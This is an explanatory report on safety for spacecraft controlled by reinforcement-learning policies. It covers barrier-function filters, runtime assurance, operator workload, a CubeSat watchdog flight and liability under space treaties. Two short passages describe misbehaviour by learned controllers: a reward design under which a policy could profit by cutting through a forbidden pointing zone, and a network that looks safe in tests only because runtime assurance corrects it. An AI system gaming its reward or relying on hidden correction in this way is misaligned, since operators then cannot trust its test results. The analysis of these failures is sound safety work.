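The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and the right side sets how fast it may shrink. A satellite far from a limit can approach it quickly, but it must slow its approach as the margin gets smaller, and at the limit the margin can't shrink at all.

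### A satellite with limited brakes

Suppose one satellite is flying straight toward another. It has the mass and thrust that Dunlap and colleagues used, 12 kg and 1 newton (N), so it can brake at a = 1/12, or about 0.083 m/s². The gap is d and the closing speed is v. Stopping takes a distance of v²/2a, so the highest speed from which the satellite can still stop in time is √(2ad). The safety margin is the difference between that speed and the actual one:

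h = √(2ad) − v.

With a gap of 24 m, the highest safe speed is 2 m/s. As the satellite gets closer, the safe speed falls at a rate of av/√(2ad). Thrust toward the target reduces the margin further, by F/12 each second for a force of F newtons. If the designer sets α(h) to 0.1h, the barrier condition becomes

−av/√(2ad) − F/12 ≥ −0.1h.

Multiplying by 12 and rearranging gives the largest force the filter will allow toward the target:

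F ≤ 1.2h − v/√(2ad).

The table shows what happens at a gap of 24 m if the network commands full thrust toward the target.

| Closing speed | Margin h | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1 N toward the target (unchanged) |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 N toward the target |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.32 N of braking |
| 2.0 m/s | 0 | 1 N of braking |

A switching system could let the network keep accelerating at speeds of 1.0 and even 1.6 m/s, then apply full braking just before the limit. It would also replace any sideways thrust the network was using to fly around the target. The filter intervenes earlier but changes only the thrust along the line between the two satellites, so the inspection can continue.

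Either system depends on accurate numbers. If a fault halves the thrust, stopping from 2 m/s takes 48 m, and the satellite hits the target at about 1.4 m/s. Dunlap and colleagues protected against faults with a separate speed limit that decreases near the target. At this distance the limit is about 0.5 m/s, from which the satellite can stop in 3 m even with half its thrust.

The filter also has to run frequently, because a satellite moving at 2 m/s covers 20 m in the ten seconds between the policy's commands. Dunlap and colleagues therefore ran it every second.

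Their filter enforced 14 limits, counting each axis separately, including limits on speed, temperature, battery charge and how close to the Sun the camera could point. When no command could satisfy them all, the filter could relax any limit except those that prevented collisions. For example, it might let a satellite exceed the speed limit to avoid hitting another.

According to Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, a network trained with runtime assurance may come to rely on it to correct risky behavior unless the reward penalizes each intervention. Such a network could look safe in every test but become dangerous as soon as an operator turned off a limit.

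The team also tested the software on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, where the networks and most versions of the runtime assurance took well under 2 milliseconds at worst, fast enough to run ten times a second. In Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, drones copied the movements of simulated satellites while the learned controller and runtime assurance directed them. The system kept inspecting within its limits despite real-world disturbances. In another test, at Georgia Tech, a person with a joystick replaced the network and the runtime assurance kept the sensor out of a forbidden zone, so the same protection can catch human mistakes as well as a network's.

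### What the operator can see and change

The STARS interface shows an operator several possible courses of action, each with a predicted trajectory. The operator can pick one or enter a manual plan. Another screen lists the safety limits, which the operator can adjust, rank by dragging, or turn off. A timeline is meant to show when the runtime assurance intervened and which limit triggered it.

Being able to turn off limits is useful when a limit is wrong for the mission or a broken sensor makes the filter block safe commands. But the safety guarantee then depends on the operator's settings. An operator who disables the minimum distance to finish an inspection could remove the protection that the network depends on. It is unclear from the published description which limits, if any, operators can't turn off.

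Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues left detailed analysis of the STARS interface's effectiveness to later work and planned a study with experienced spacecraft operators. The results do not appear to have been published. In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues recommend testing interfaces with people early in development, but they report no such tests of STARS.

AFRL's program intended to use the scale in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022). Level 4 requires a tester to find the system acceptable and understandable under several conditions. Level 5 requires the same judgment from an operator in a simulated environment, and higher levels require direct evaluation with operators. Without published operator results, it is hard to place the complete STARS system above level 4, however well its runtime assurance works.

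### Why monitoring is difficult

Operators of automated satellites spend most of their time monitoring, which tends to weaken their situational awareness. Buchner (2025), in *Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training*, uses a three-level definition of situational awareness: noticing the important facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. An operator may notice that a wheel is spinning quickly without realizing that the satellite will soon be unable to turn.

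Satellites make this harder because the operator cannot see them directly and often has to work out their three-dimensional motion from numbers and flat graphs. In Buchner's experiments, three-dimensional displays improved situational awareness when people monitored simulated spacecraft and improved performance when they could also intervene. Virtual reality headsets added no further benefit during operations. The experiments are good evidence for three-dimensional displays, but they do not establish how many satellites one person can follow.

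Research in other fields, such as radar monitoring, has long found that vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events, declines during a long watch. There is little direct evidence from satellite operations. *Strategy development pilot study of sleep-restricted operators using small satellites with displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018) found that people who were well rested in their first session made better use of extra information on a display. The related thesis *A pilot study of fatigue and situation awareness* (2016) had only eight participants. These results support letting operators rest before training, but they don't show how quickly attention fades during a quiet shift.

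Automation that usually works can also make people rely on it too much. Buchner distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means doing nothing when there is no alarm. Missed problems reduce reliance, while false alarms reduce both. Operators may therefore learn to ignore alarms if an interface raises one at every small irregularity.

Suppose an operator supervises 12 satellites, each with a ground pass every 100 minutes. That makes about 5,200 passes in 30 days. If only one pass involves a real fault and the monitor gives a false alarm on 1% of the others, the operator gets about 52 false alarms for one real fault. Runtime assurance could add many more alarms. A filter that checks each satellite every second and makes a small correction 1% of the time would correct the fleet's commands 432 times an hour. Most of those corrections belong in a log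 like the STARS timeline. An alarm makes more sense when the filter keeps making large corrections or has to relax a limit.

An operator's trust may also lag behind a satellite's performance, because the operator gets new information only during contact. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) models supervisors' trust in autonomous systems in general, allowing for intermittent communication and different responses to good and bad performance. The researchers fitted the model to responses from 51 people. It could help an interface estimate trust without constantly asking about it, but it has not yet been shown to prevent mistakes in satellite operations.

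### Twelve satellites, in theory

*Information Visualization for Supporting Short-Term and Long-Term Situation Awareness* (Tortel, Martinie and Palanque, 2024) describes a shift from one operator handling one satellite to a few operators managing a constellation. Little research has examined how many spacecraft one operator can supervise, and the review *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* drew mainly on studies of air traffic control and uncrewed vehicles.

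Research on robots provides a simple estimate called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a satellite can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to prepare it for the next unattended period. If each satellite can work for 110 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of satellites one operator can supervise, is 110/10 + 1, or 12. After attending to the first satellite, the operator has just enough time to attend to the other 11 before returning to it.

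This schedule has no room for breaks or surprises, and it assumes that the operator can switch between satellites instantly. If the operator needs 5 minutes to remember what each satellite was doing, the interaction time rises to 15 minutes and the fan-out falls to 8.

Ground passes also reduce the number of satellites one operator can supervise. If the operator can work on a satellite only during a 10-minute pass, and each satellite has one every 100 minutes, the operator can handle at most ten satellites, even if the passes are perfectly spaced. Skipping a pass would leave a satellite unattended for 190 minutes, well beyond its neglect time.

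Random alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose each satellite needs 10 minutes of attention on average once every two hours, but at unpredictable times. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

wait = 10ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) minutes,

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that the alarms take up.

| Satellites | Operator's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
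| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 12 | 100% | Keeps growing |

At the theoretical fan-out of 12 satellites, the operator never catches up. If the average wait must not exceed 10 minutes, one operator can supervise at most 8 satellites, and some alarms will still wait much longer.

Simultaneous alarms are worse still. If all 12 satellites raise one together, the last waits 110 minutes. This is a real possibility when every satellite runs the same policy, because a bad update or an unfamiliar situation could affect all of them at once. A solar storm could also trigger alarms across the fleet. Sharing the fleet among several operators shortens the queue when alarms are independent, but a common fault could still overwhelm all the operators. Staffing plans should therefore account for how many satellites could fail together, as well as how many need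 attention on an average day.

Longer neglect times would let one operator supervise more satellites, and runtime assurance can provide them by handling routine problems without a person. But the operator then sees mostly difficult cases, which may take longer than 10 minutes each. If neglect time doubles to 220 minutes and interaction time doubles to 20, the fan-out is still 12.

### When the next pass comes too late

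Changes made through the STARS interface reached the controllers in real time in the laboratory, but an operator of satellites in low orbit may have to wait for the next pass. The table compares a 90-minute gap, like the one between Sentinel-3's passes, with some of the times in the inspection example.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Crossing the 24 m gap at 0.5 m/s | 48 seconds |
| Drift without thrusters that the filter checks for collisions | 8 minutes |
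| Example inspection by three satellites | 58 minutes |
| Wait between passes | 90 minutes |

The whole inspection could take place between two passes. A supervisor who sees the satellites only before and after the inspection can't stop a collision, however good the interface is. A relay satellite could carry a stop command, but 48 seconds is still very little time to notice the problem, understand it and respond.

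The supervisor therefore has to make useful decisions earlier. One option is to begin the closest approach at the start of a pass and let the satellites move closer than a chosen distance only with a person's approval. Without approval, they stay at that distance. Another option is to require a path that would remain safe without thrust for longer than the wait. The filter checks about 8 minutes of drift, so the check would have to cover more than ten times as long. Dunlap and colleagues checked a full orbit of about 102 minutes at the end of each inspection, which would be long enough to cover the wait.

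A satellite can also retreat to a parking path. Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues describe one such path, an ellipse around the target that a satellite can follow without using fuel. This would give the operator time to work out what went wrong, though small forces such as air drag would eventually push a real satellite off the path.

The situation may have changed by the next pass. Even at 0.1 m/s, a satellite can travel about 500 m in 90 minutes. Runtime assurance should therefore check the operator's scripted commands too, since a command based on old telemetry could be more dangerous than the one it replaces. If a faulty sensor makes the filter malfunction, the operator needs a way to turn off the affected limit. That change could expire at the end of the pass unless the operator renews it, so that a temporary fix doesn't leave the satellite unprotected for hours.

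A satellite doing an inspection can, by default, wait somewhere safe until a person approves its next step. Waiting is dangerous for a satellite on a collision course, so its default may have to be a burn that people approved in advance and can still cancel.

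## A CubeSat flight with staged testing and a performance watchdog

A supervisor who can't reach a satellite between passes would benefit from early warning that its learned policy is about to perform badly. A 2026 flight tested a monitor, called a watchdog, meant to give that warning. The satellite was a six-unit CubeSat, roughly 30 by 20 by 10 cm, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning chose where it should point. Hobbs and colleagues, most of whom work at The Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit that advises the government on space programs, describe the flight and the earlier ground tests. The watchdog's performance prediction began to fall almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement. But this is a single case, and a simple calculation of the Sun's position could probably have given a similar warning.

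### Choosing directions instead of driving the wheels

The policy had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun, without turning the satellite more than necessary. The target direction was defined relative to the orbit, like "straight down" or "straight ahead". The Sun appears to circle the satellite once per orbit relative to such directions, so it can repeatedly come close to the target direction.

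The policy produced waypoints, meaning orientations for the satellite to turn to, and conventional software then worked out the wheel commands. On InnoCube, by contrast, the network that Djebko and colleagues trained set the torque of each wheel directly.

A policy that chooses waypoints needs a less detailed model of the hardware, because the conventional controller can correct for a wheel that responds slowly on the way to each waypoint. This probably narrows the simulation-to-reality gap, but the policy has less control over what happens between waypoints. For example, two waypoints might each be a safe 50 degrees from the Sun, but on opposite sides, so the shortest turn between them would sweep the sensor straight across the Sun.

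Runtime assurance is also harder to add at this level because a filter needs access to the wheel commands. Different companies may supply different layers of the software, so the team that writes the waypoint policy may not have that access. Hobbs and colleagues suggest switching to a backup or using a command reference governor, which changes the target a controller receives instead of the command it sends. The governor can't directly limit torque or turning speed.

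### When no policy can meet both requirements

The two pointing requirements conflict when the Sun gets close to the target direction. If the angle between them is s, and s is less than 45 degrees, the smallest pointing error that keeps the sensor safe is

smallest error = 45° − s.

When the Sun is 35 degrees from the target direction, the sensor has to point at least 10 degrees off target. When the Sun is 15 degrees away, this minimum error reaches the 30-degree limit. If the Sun is any closer, even a perfect policy must either exceed that limit or point the sensor too close to the Sun.

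In orbit, the policy followed the target direction while the Sun was far away and turned the sensor aside as the Sun approached. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the pointing error passed 30 degrees, while the sensor stayed more than 45 degrees from the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues count this as failing the mission requirement. Turning aside may still have been right, since missing some pointing time is usually better than damaging a sensor.

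### The trust gap

Hobbs and colleagues use the term "trust gap" for a circular problem. Operators won't give a new autonomous system many chances to fly until they trust it, but building that trust requires extensive testing.

Hobbs and colleagues argue that conventional spacecraft testing doesn't close the gap because it concentrates on whether the software runs correctly on the flight computer. Engineers often test this by feeding the software data recorded from a simulation. A learned policy could pass such a test while making bad decisions, because its commands don't affect the recorded data. If it commands a turn in the wrong direction, the next reading still shows a satellite that turned the right way. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want every stage of testing to be closed-loop, meaning that each command changes the simulated satellite and the policy has to deal with the result.

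Mathematical proof would be another way to earn trust. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) analyzes a network that controls the relative motion of spacecraft and identifies regions in which every trajectory, not just a tested sample, stays within the mission's tolerances. Hobbs and colleagues consider such proofs still impractical for complex spacecraft control.

They also rely on runtime assurance to protect the satellite while it runs a policy they do not fully trust. The most useful data come from close to the satellite's limits, where testing is most dangerous. If the protection corrects a bad command instead of ending the experiment, the team also learns more from a short test window.

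### From simple simulation to orbit

The team tested the policy with progressively more real equipment.

| Stage | Real equipment | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook simulation | None | Thousands |
| More detailed simulation of the satellite | None | Not stated |
| Processor in the loop | Spacecraft processor | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | Processor, attitude control board, reaction wheels | 8 |
| Orbit | Whole satellite | Not stated |

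The team trained the policy in the first simulation, which used basic equations of motion, and then ran stress tests to search for combinations of conditions that would make it fail. The second simulation used a model of the actual satellite in Basilisk, the simulator that the Colorado and Würzburg teams also used.

In the processor tests, the policy ran on the spacecraft's processor and exchanged messages in a continuous loop with Basilisk, which simulated the satellite on an ordinary computer. The hardware tests inserted a twin of the satellite's attitude control board between the two, so the policy's commands passed through real control electronics. The team skipped a further stage, in which robotic arms or drones copy a satellite's movements, mainly because this policy did not use cameras or other sensors that the stage would test.

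The processor tests revealed an error in the waypoint calculation. They also showed that the policy sent new waypoints too often for the satellite to settle between turns. If a turn takes a minute and a new command arrives every 20 seconds, for example, the policy keeps responding to errors that its previous command is already correcting. The team reduced the command frequency.

Ten tests can be enough to find problems like these, because a wrong formula or a bad interval affects nearly every run, but they are far too few to find rare failures. Even if all 18 processor and hardware tests had succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 15%. The actual evidence is weaker because the team changed the software between tests. Three thousand clean runs of the simple simulation would lower the limit to about 0.1%, but only for failures that the simulation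 can produce.

In the hardware tests, Hobbs and colleagues also had not yet deliberately introduced sensor and wheel faults or measured the force the wheels actually produced. InnoCube's wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds, and eight tests with healthy wheels would not show how this policy and its controller perform when that happens.

For future missions, the team recommends doing most development in simple simulations, using processor tests to check timing and interfaces, and saving hardware tests for dangerous scenarios or final designs. This seems sensible given where the team found its errors. Under the framework, a policy must also meet criteria before moving to the next stage, but Hobbs and colleagues do not give the thresholds they used for this flight, so another team would have to choose its own.

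### How closely the ground tests matched the flight

The textbook simulation, processor tests and hardware tests all reproduced the policy's main behavior in orbit, which was to follow the target direction and then turn away as the Sun approached. The satellite's orientation in ground tests and in flight usually differed by less than 5 degrees, and the largest differences came while it was settling after a big turn. Its rotation rates also matched well, apart from small differences in settling and noise.

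Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground testing can accurately predict behavior in orbit, but they made these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. They explain that nobody could know those conditions precisely days or weeks ahead, so preflight tests can give only trends and likely limits on performance. The comparisons therefore support the accuracy of the simulators more than the team's ability to forecast a particular flight.

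A 5-degree error is small next to a 30-degree pointing allowance, but it could matter near the Sun. If a ground test shows the sensor passing 48 degrees from the Sun, a 5-degree error in the wrong direction would bring it to 43 degrees in flight, inside the forbidden zone. A team that relies on simulation needs a safety buffer larger than the simulator's error. Hobbs and colleagues include a buffer beyond the sensor's field of view.

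Simulation and flight seem to match better here than on InnoCube, where the learned controller took almost twice as long to settle in orbit as in simulation. But the two results are not directly comparable, because InnoCube's policy had to settle within 1 degree and controlled the unreliable wheels directly. A loose tolerance and a conventional low-level controller both make it easier for a simulation to match a flight.

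### How the BetterNet watchdog works

A neural network passes numbers from layer to layer to produce its output. These intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the situation. BetterNet, The Aerospace Corporation's watchdog, uses them to predict how well the policy will perform.

1. **Collect examples.** Engineers run the policy in simulation, recording its activations and a measure of performance that they choose. Here, the measure was whether the satellite met both the pointing and the Sun requirements.
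2. **Fit a model.** They fit a statistical model that links patterns of activations to performance.
3. **Monitor the policy.** During a mission, the model takes the current activations and estimates the probability that the policy will meet its requirements. It also calculates an outlier score, which rises when the activations are unlike the examples used to fit the model.

Earlier monitors mostly looked for unfamiliar inputs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons are active when a network correctly classifies its training images. Those patterns, and others that differ by only a few neurons, form a "comfort zone", and the monitor treats any pattern outside it as suspicious. *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers* (2020) uses a second network to reconstruct each input. If the reconstruction error exceeds a fixed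 threshold, the watchdog treats the input as invalid.

Both methods would miss a policy that is about to fail in familiar conditions. In the flight, BetterNet's outlier score stayed low while its performance prediction fell. The situation resembled the simulations, which had included cases where the satellite lost its target. The outlier score is still useful because it indicates when to distrust a prediction of good performance because the model has never processed anything similar.

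When BetterNet monitors a static network, the activations depend entirely on the network's inputs, so they contain no independent information about the satellite. As with the battery shield, a faulty sensor could therefore mislead both the policy and its monitor, unless the false reading creates an unusual combination of inputs.

### Was the warning useful?

BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the 30-degree requirement about 350 seconds later. Hobbs and colleagues don't give the threshold at which the watchdog would have raised an alarm. If the prediction had fallen steadily from 100% to zero over those 350 seconds, an alarm set at 90% would have given more than five minutes' warning, and one set at 50% slightly less than three. The 90% setting would probably also produce more false alarms.

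They report no false-alarm rate for the flight, and a single case isn't enough to estimate one. That would require many periods in which the policy performed well, to see how often the prediction fell anyway. A CubeSat could collect such data fairly quickly. At about 15 orbits a day, with one approach by the Sun on each, a week would provide about 105 cases, and changing the target direction would vary how close the Sun came.

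An earlier test of BetterNet has the same gap. Aerospace America, the magazine of a US aerospace engineering society, reports that the watchdog caught nine out of ten bad results from software that estimated an object's position and orientation from images taken in space. This is promising, but the figure doesn't show how many good results the watchdog also rejected, and a watchdog that rejected everything would catch every bad result.

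A fair test would also compare BetterNet with a simple alarm based on the angle between the Sun and the target direction. In a 95-minute orbit, the Sun's direction can move relative to the orbit by up to 3.8 degrees per minute. If the Sun was approaching the target direction at that speed, and the policy lost the target when the angle was 15 degrees, the angle would have been 45 degrees about 475 seconds earlier. An alarm set at 45 degrees would have gone off at about 775 seconds, before BetterNet's prediction started to fall. The flight's exact geometry may have differed, but software can predict the Sun's position and the satellite's orbit well enough to identify such conflicts hours ahead.

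The calculation would be less useful for failures that come from the policy itself, such as when it handles a combination of inputs badly for no obvious reason. Operators most need a watchdog for these failures, and none occurred on this flight.

The right response to an alarm also depends on the kind of failure. If the policy is making a mistake, the satellite can switch to a conventional controller. If the Sun is too close to the target direction, switching would not help, because no other controller can meet both requirements. Rescheduling the observation would be better. A few minutes' notice could be enough for onboard planning software to do this, but probably not for an operator waiting for the next pass.

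### Protection that only watched

In July, AFRL (2026) announced what appears to be the same flight. AFRL does not name The Aerospace Corporation or BetterNet, but it also describes an AI watchdog, runtime assurance and a network trained with reinforcement learning that steered a CubeSat. AFRL says operators sent the network up to the satellite, and it controlled the satellite's orientation "within a single orbit and without human intervention".

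The watchdog and the runtime assurance ran in "shadow mode", meaning they calculated what they would do but could not change the policy's commands. Hobbs and colleagues write that they evaluated BetterNet on data from the mission, which could mean they analyzed it after the flight. Alternatively, BetterNet may have run during the flight, with the published graph produced later from recordings. Either way, it did not switch control to a backup, so the flight did not test whether a satellite can safely act on its warnings.

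Shadow mode is a sensible first step, because a faulty protection system could otherwise ruin a good maneuver. But it has the same weakness as testing with recorded data. If the runtime assurance would have changed a command at 600 seconds, for example, the satellite would have followed a different path from then on, so the rest of the recording no longer shows what the protection would have done. Shadow mode can reveal when the first intervention would have happened and how often the system flags normal behavior, but not whether its interventions work.

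It also means that this runtime assurance could not have kept the sensor away from the Sun if the policy had failed. Neither account describes what would have stopped the policy or whether an operator could have ended the test early. The satellite may well have had conventional protections, such as safe mode. The team had accepted the risk largely because of its ground tests, and the stakes were lower than for a policy that controls thrusters.

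Hobbs and colleagues leave the runtime assurance results to a later paper. Until they publish those results, the flight is evidence that the policy behaved well on one satellite for a short time. AFRL's statement that the "foundational capabilities of neural network control" are now proven in orbit is too strong. Hobbs and colleagues mention flight tests but don't say how many there were, and the detailed results show one scenario.

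### What a penalty alone misses

Simulation can test a pointing limit far more often than a flight can. Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) ran 10,000 simulated turns with and without a safety filter in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Deep reinforcement learning-based spacecraft attitude control with pointing keep-out constraint* (2025), enforced the limit through the reward.

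Their simulated spacecraft had to turn by 80 to 180 degrees while keeping a camera out of a cone of forbidden directions. The policy set the torque about each axis ten times a second. It first learned to turn without a forbidden zone. Yang and Ben-Larbi then placed the zone across the shortest route, so the policy had to learn a detour. Their reward subtracted, at every step outside the zone,

penalty = 10 × exp(−66 × margin),

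where the margin is the angle between the camera and the edge of the zone, in radians. The penalty is only 0.03 points at a margin of 5 degrees, but it rises to 3.2 at 1 degree and 10 inside the zone. A step spent on target earns up to 10 points.

With these numbers, a policy could score higher by cutting through the edge of the zone to reach the target sooner. Half a second inside the zone loses about 50 points, plus smaller penalties on either side, while arriving one second sooner gains about 90. Training discounts later rewards, which reduces the shortcut's advantage but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Some of the violations may instead come from incomplete training.

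For the filtered runs, Yang and Ben-Larbi added a barrier-function filter like the one in STARS, so that the spacecraft could always stop turning toward the zone in time. The filter's main setting determines how much braking is assumed to be available.

| 10,000 simulated turns | No filter | Filter | Overcautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the forbidden zone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Did not settle on target | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
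| Average time to settle | 27.8 s | 28.5 s | 37.2 s |

At a violation rate of 2.66%, a satellite that made 20 such turns a day would point its camera into the zone about once every two days. The filter prevented every violation and added less than a second per turn. The overcautious version assumed one twenty-fifth as much braking, so at the same distance it let the camera approach the zone only one-fifth as fast. It was just as safe but much slower, and more than three times as many turns failed to settle.

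The filter did not ensure that the policy completed every turn. Yang and Ben-Larbi checked the 0.22% of turns that did not settle and found that the policy was responsible. The satellite sometimes stopped slightly off target and sometimes kept circling around the wrong direction. A watchdog would be more useful than a filter for these failures, because the satellite stays within its safety limit while missing its target.

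The simulation included no outside disturbances and only one forbidden zone, so the zero in the table applies to an idealized case. The conflict was also easier than the CubeSat's, because the simulated spacecraft could reach its target by going around the zone, while in orbit the zone around the Sun could cover the target. The filter would protect the sensor in both situations, but if the target were covered, someone would still have to decide what the satellite should do instead.

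### Updating or training a policy in orbit

Hobbs and colleagues expect learned control to develop in at least three phases. In the first, which is the current approach, engineers train the policy only on the ground before the flight. In the second, they keep training it on the ground with new flight data and periodically upload a new version. In the third, the satellite trains the policy onboard, using more efficient algorithms or better computers.

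The staged tests fit the first two phases. Engineers can repeat the tests before each upload, although frequent updates would pressure engineers to repeat only some. To save time, they could run the old and new networks through the same simulations and concentrate on the cases where the networks' actions differ. They could also fly the new network in shadow mode first, although this would not show the consequences of its commands because the spacecraft would not carry them out.

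The team would also need to refit the watchdog's model, or at least check it again, each time the network is updated. BetterNet's model links the activations of one particular network to performance, and a retrained network may use the same neurons differently even if it behaves almost identically.

This problem becomes much bigger if the satellite trains its own policy. Hobbs and colleagues say onboard training would limit testing before a new policy takes control, so safety would depend heavily on watchdogs and runtime assurance. But each training update could make a watchdog like BetterNet less accurate, and refitting it on board would create a second model that had not been tested on the ground. A filter based on the satellite's motion would avoid this problem because the angle to the Sun and the available braking don't depend on which network issues the command. It could keep the sensor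 safe even if the policy's performance steadily declined.

A simpler way to detect that decline would be to measure the pointing error directly and restore the last tested network when the error grew too large. This would give no advance warning, but it wouldn't need refitting after each update. Hobbs and colleagues say that verifying a policy that keeps learning in orbit will need additional techniques, and that nobody has yet established concrete steps for doing it.

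## Treaties, licences and technical standards

The teams that have flown learned policies largely chose their own tests and safety limits, and outside oversight is much less specific. Treaties make governments responsible for their companies' satellites, whether a person or a neural network selects a maneuver. Licensing rules deal mainly with sharing data and reporting results. As of early October 2026, handbooks gave the most direct advice on automated maneuvers and machine learning in spacecraft, but private operators generally don't have to follow them.

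### What a government has to supervise

The Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in 1967, sets the basic rules for countries' activities in space. Under Article VI, reprinted in a United Nations collection of treaties (2002), each country is internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. Companies need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate country, so a government must keep supervising a satellite after licensing it.

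Article VI requires a government to supervise the operator, but it does not require a person to approve each satellite burn. A government could probably fulfil this duty through licence conditions, regular reports and the power to step in. But the treaty does not define "continuing supervision", and a government that does not know which decisions an operator's software makes, or whether anyone can stop that software, has a weak claim to be supervising a fleet of thousands of satellites.

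Some governments also monitor collision risk themselves. The UK National Space Operations Centre's *How we protected the UK and space in June 2026* (2026) reports that collision risks to UK-licensed satellites rose 12% between May and June but stayed below the 12-month average. Such monitoring can show that a satellite keeps making risky passes, but usually not whether the cause is bad tracking, a poor rule or a badly trained policy.

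Article IX also requires countries to act with "due regard" for one another's interests, and to consult before any activity they have reason to believe could cause harmful interference. A plan to test an unproven avoidance policy in a crowded orbital shell might require consultation, though a routine avoidance burn would be very unlikely to.

### A hypothetical collision

Suppose a US company launches a satellite from Florida and lets a learned policy control the satellite's avoidance burns. A Japanese satellite is due to pass close by, and its operator has announced that it will hold its course. The warnings put the probability of collision (Pc) at 1 in 2,000. The policy waits through two tracking updates and then commands a burn in the wrong direction, and the satellites collide.

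Under the Liability Convention of 1972, Japan would claim compensation from the United States, not from the company. The United States is a "launching State" because the satellite took off from its territory. The term also covers any country that launches a satellite or procures its launch, so one satellite can have several launching States.

If the satellite had fallen on a house in Japan, the United States would have had to pay without proof of fault. For damage in orbit, however, Article III makes a launching state liable only if the damage is due to "its fault or the fault of persons ...".

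The Convention does not define fault. A neural network is not a person, so Japan would have to find fault in what people did. It could argue that the company trained the policy on too few encounters of this kind, flew it despite known failures, turned off a filter that would have blocked the burn, or had nobody available to cancel it. Japan could also blame the US government for licensing the satellite without asking how it avoids collisions. People would have made most of these choices months before the collision, in the settings where Oktenli argues that automation hides human judgment.

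The collision alone would not prove fault, since even flawless software that follows the common 1-in-10,000 threshold will occasionally fail to prevent one. In the example, the collision probability was five times that threshold, so the policy's decision to wait needs a stronger defense. Waiting could still have been reasonable if enough time remained for a later burn. The burn in the wrong direction would be much harder to justify.

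Japan would also have to show that the fault caused the damage. The company's choice of a learned policy looks important if an ordinary rule with the same information would have triggered a burn at the first warning and avoided the collision. If the collision would have happened under that rule too, the cause may have been bad tracking.

A claims commission might treat non-binding advice, such as NASA's 1-in-10,000 threshold or its request for an abort command, as evidence of what a careful operator does. This could discourage some operators from publishing strict standards of their own, because a claimant could later hold them to those standards.

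### When other satellites are involved

Suppose debris from the collision destroys a $200 million satellite belonging to a third country, Brazil. If either the United States or Japan was at fault, the Convention would let Brazil claim the whole amount from either of them, and the two would then divide the cost according to their shares of the fault. If the United States was 75% at fault, it would bear $150 million and Japan $50 million. If nobody could establish the shares, each would bear $100 million.

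In this example, missing records would save the United States $50 million. The equal split is a sensible way to settle a case without evidence, but it gives the side more at fault little reason to keep good logs.

The Convention excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals. A collision between a Starlink satellite and an Amazon satellite would therefore fall mostly under US law and any contract between the companies. The two companies already have disputes over encounters between their satellites.

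### Records that could prove fault

To reconstruct what happened, investigators would need:

- the conjunction messages and tracking data, with the time each one arrived;
- the policy's exact inputs at every decision, including its decisions to wait;
- the version of the network and the safety limits in use;
- the policy's commands, any changes by runtime assurance, and what the thrusters actually did;
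- the plans the operator published, and any approval or cancellation by a person;
- the test results and the failures the company knew about before the flight.

Engineers can easily reproduce each decision of a static network by feeding it the recorded inputs, and they can give the same inputs to a fixed rule for comparison. The inputs take up little storage. A policy that takes 50 four-byte numbers for a decision every 15 minutes would need about 19 kB a day, or 7 MB a year. A policy that keeps learning in orbit would be harder to reconstruct, because the operator would need a copy of every version. The operator would also need test records to show that flying the policy was reasonable, since replaying its decisions can't show that.

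A collision would destroy any logs still on board. If a satellite contacts the ground every 100 minutes, the operator could lose the record of up to 100 minutes of decisions, probably including the most important ones. The operator should therefore have the satellite send down its inputs and planned burn before each burn whenever it has a link.

The operator would also have to keep the records for years, because a claim could take three and a half years to decide, even without extensions. Japan would generally have one year to present its claim, and the two countries would then have a year to negotiate. Forming a claims commission could take another six months, and the commission would have a year to decide. Its decision binds the two countries only if they have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

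The Convention gives the commission no explicit power to make a company hand over its logs. A duty to keep and disclose them would have to come from national law or a licence.

### What SpaceX's reports leave out

The FCC licenses satellites' use of radio, and its rules also cover debris and collision risk. SpaceX reports to the FCC every six months under commitments that the agency recorded in a Starlink license modification in April 2021 and a Starlink authorization in December 2022. SpaceX made these commitments voluntarily, but it is probably not free to drop them now. Its reporting also refers to "the conditions of its license", which require an extra report if three disposals fail within a year.

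The reports give unusually detailed results, including the threshold for a maneuver, the number of maneuvers and the cases in which the risk did not fall. The latest report also names four satellites that had disposal failures and gives a suspected cause and a remedy for each.

SpaceX's reports to the FCC contain little about how its software makes decisions. For each report, the FCC asks how many conjunctions SpaceX identified and how many led to action. SpaceX gives the number of maneuvers but not the number of conjunctions, so readers can't work out what share led to no maneuver. The reports also omit how the software chooses a path, how often a person cancels or changes a burn, and when SpaceX last changed the software. SpaceX could therefore replace its planner with a learned policy without the change showing in the next report.

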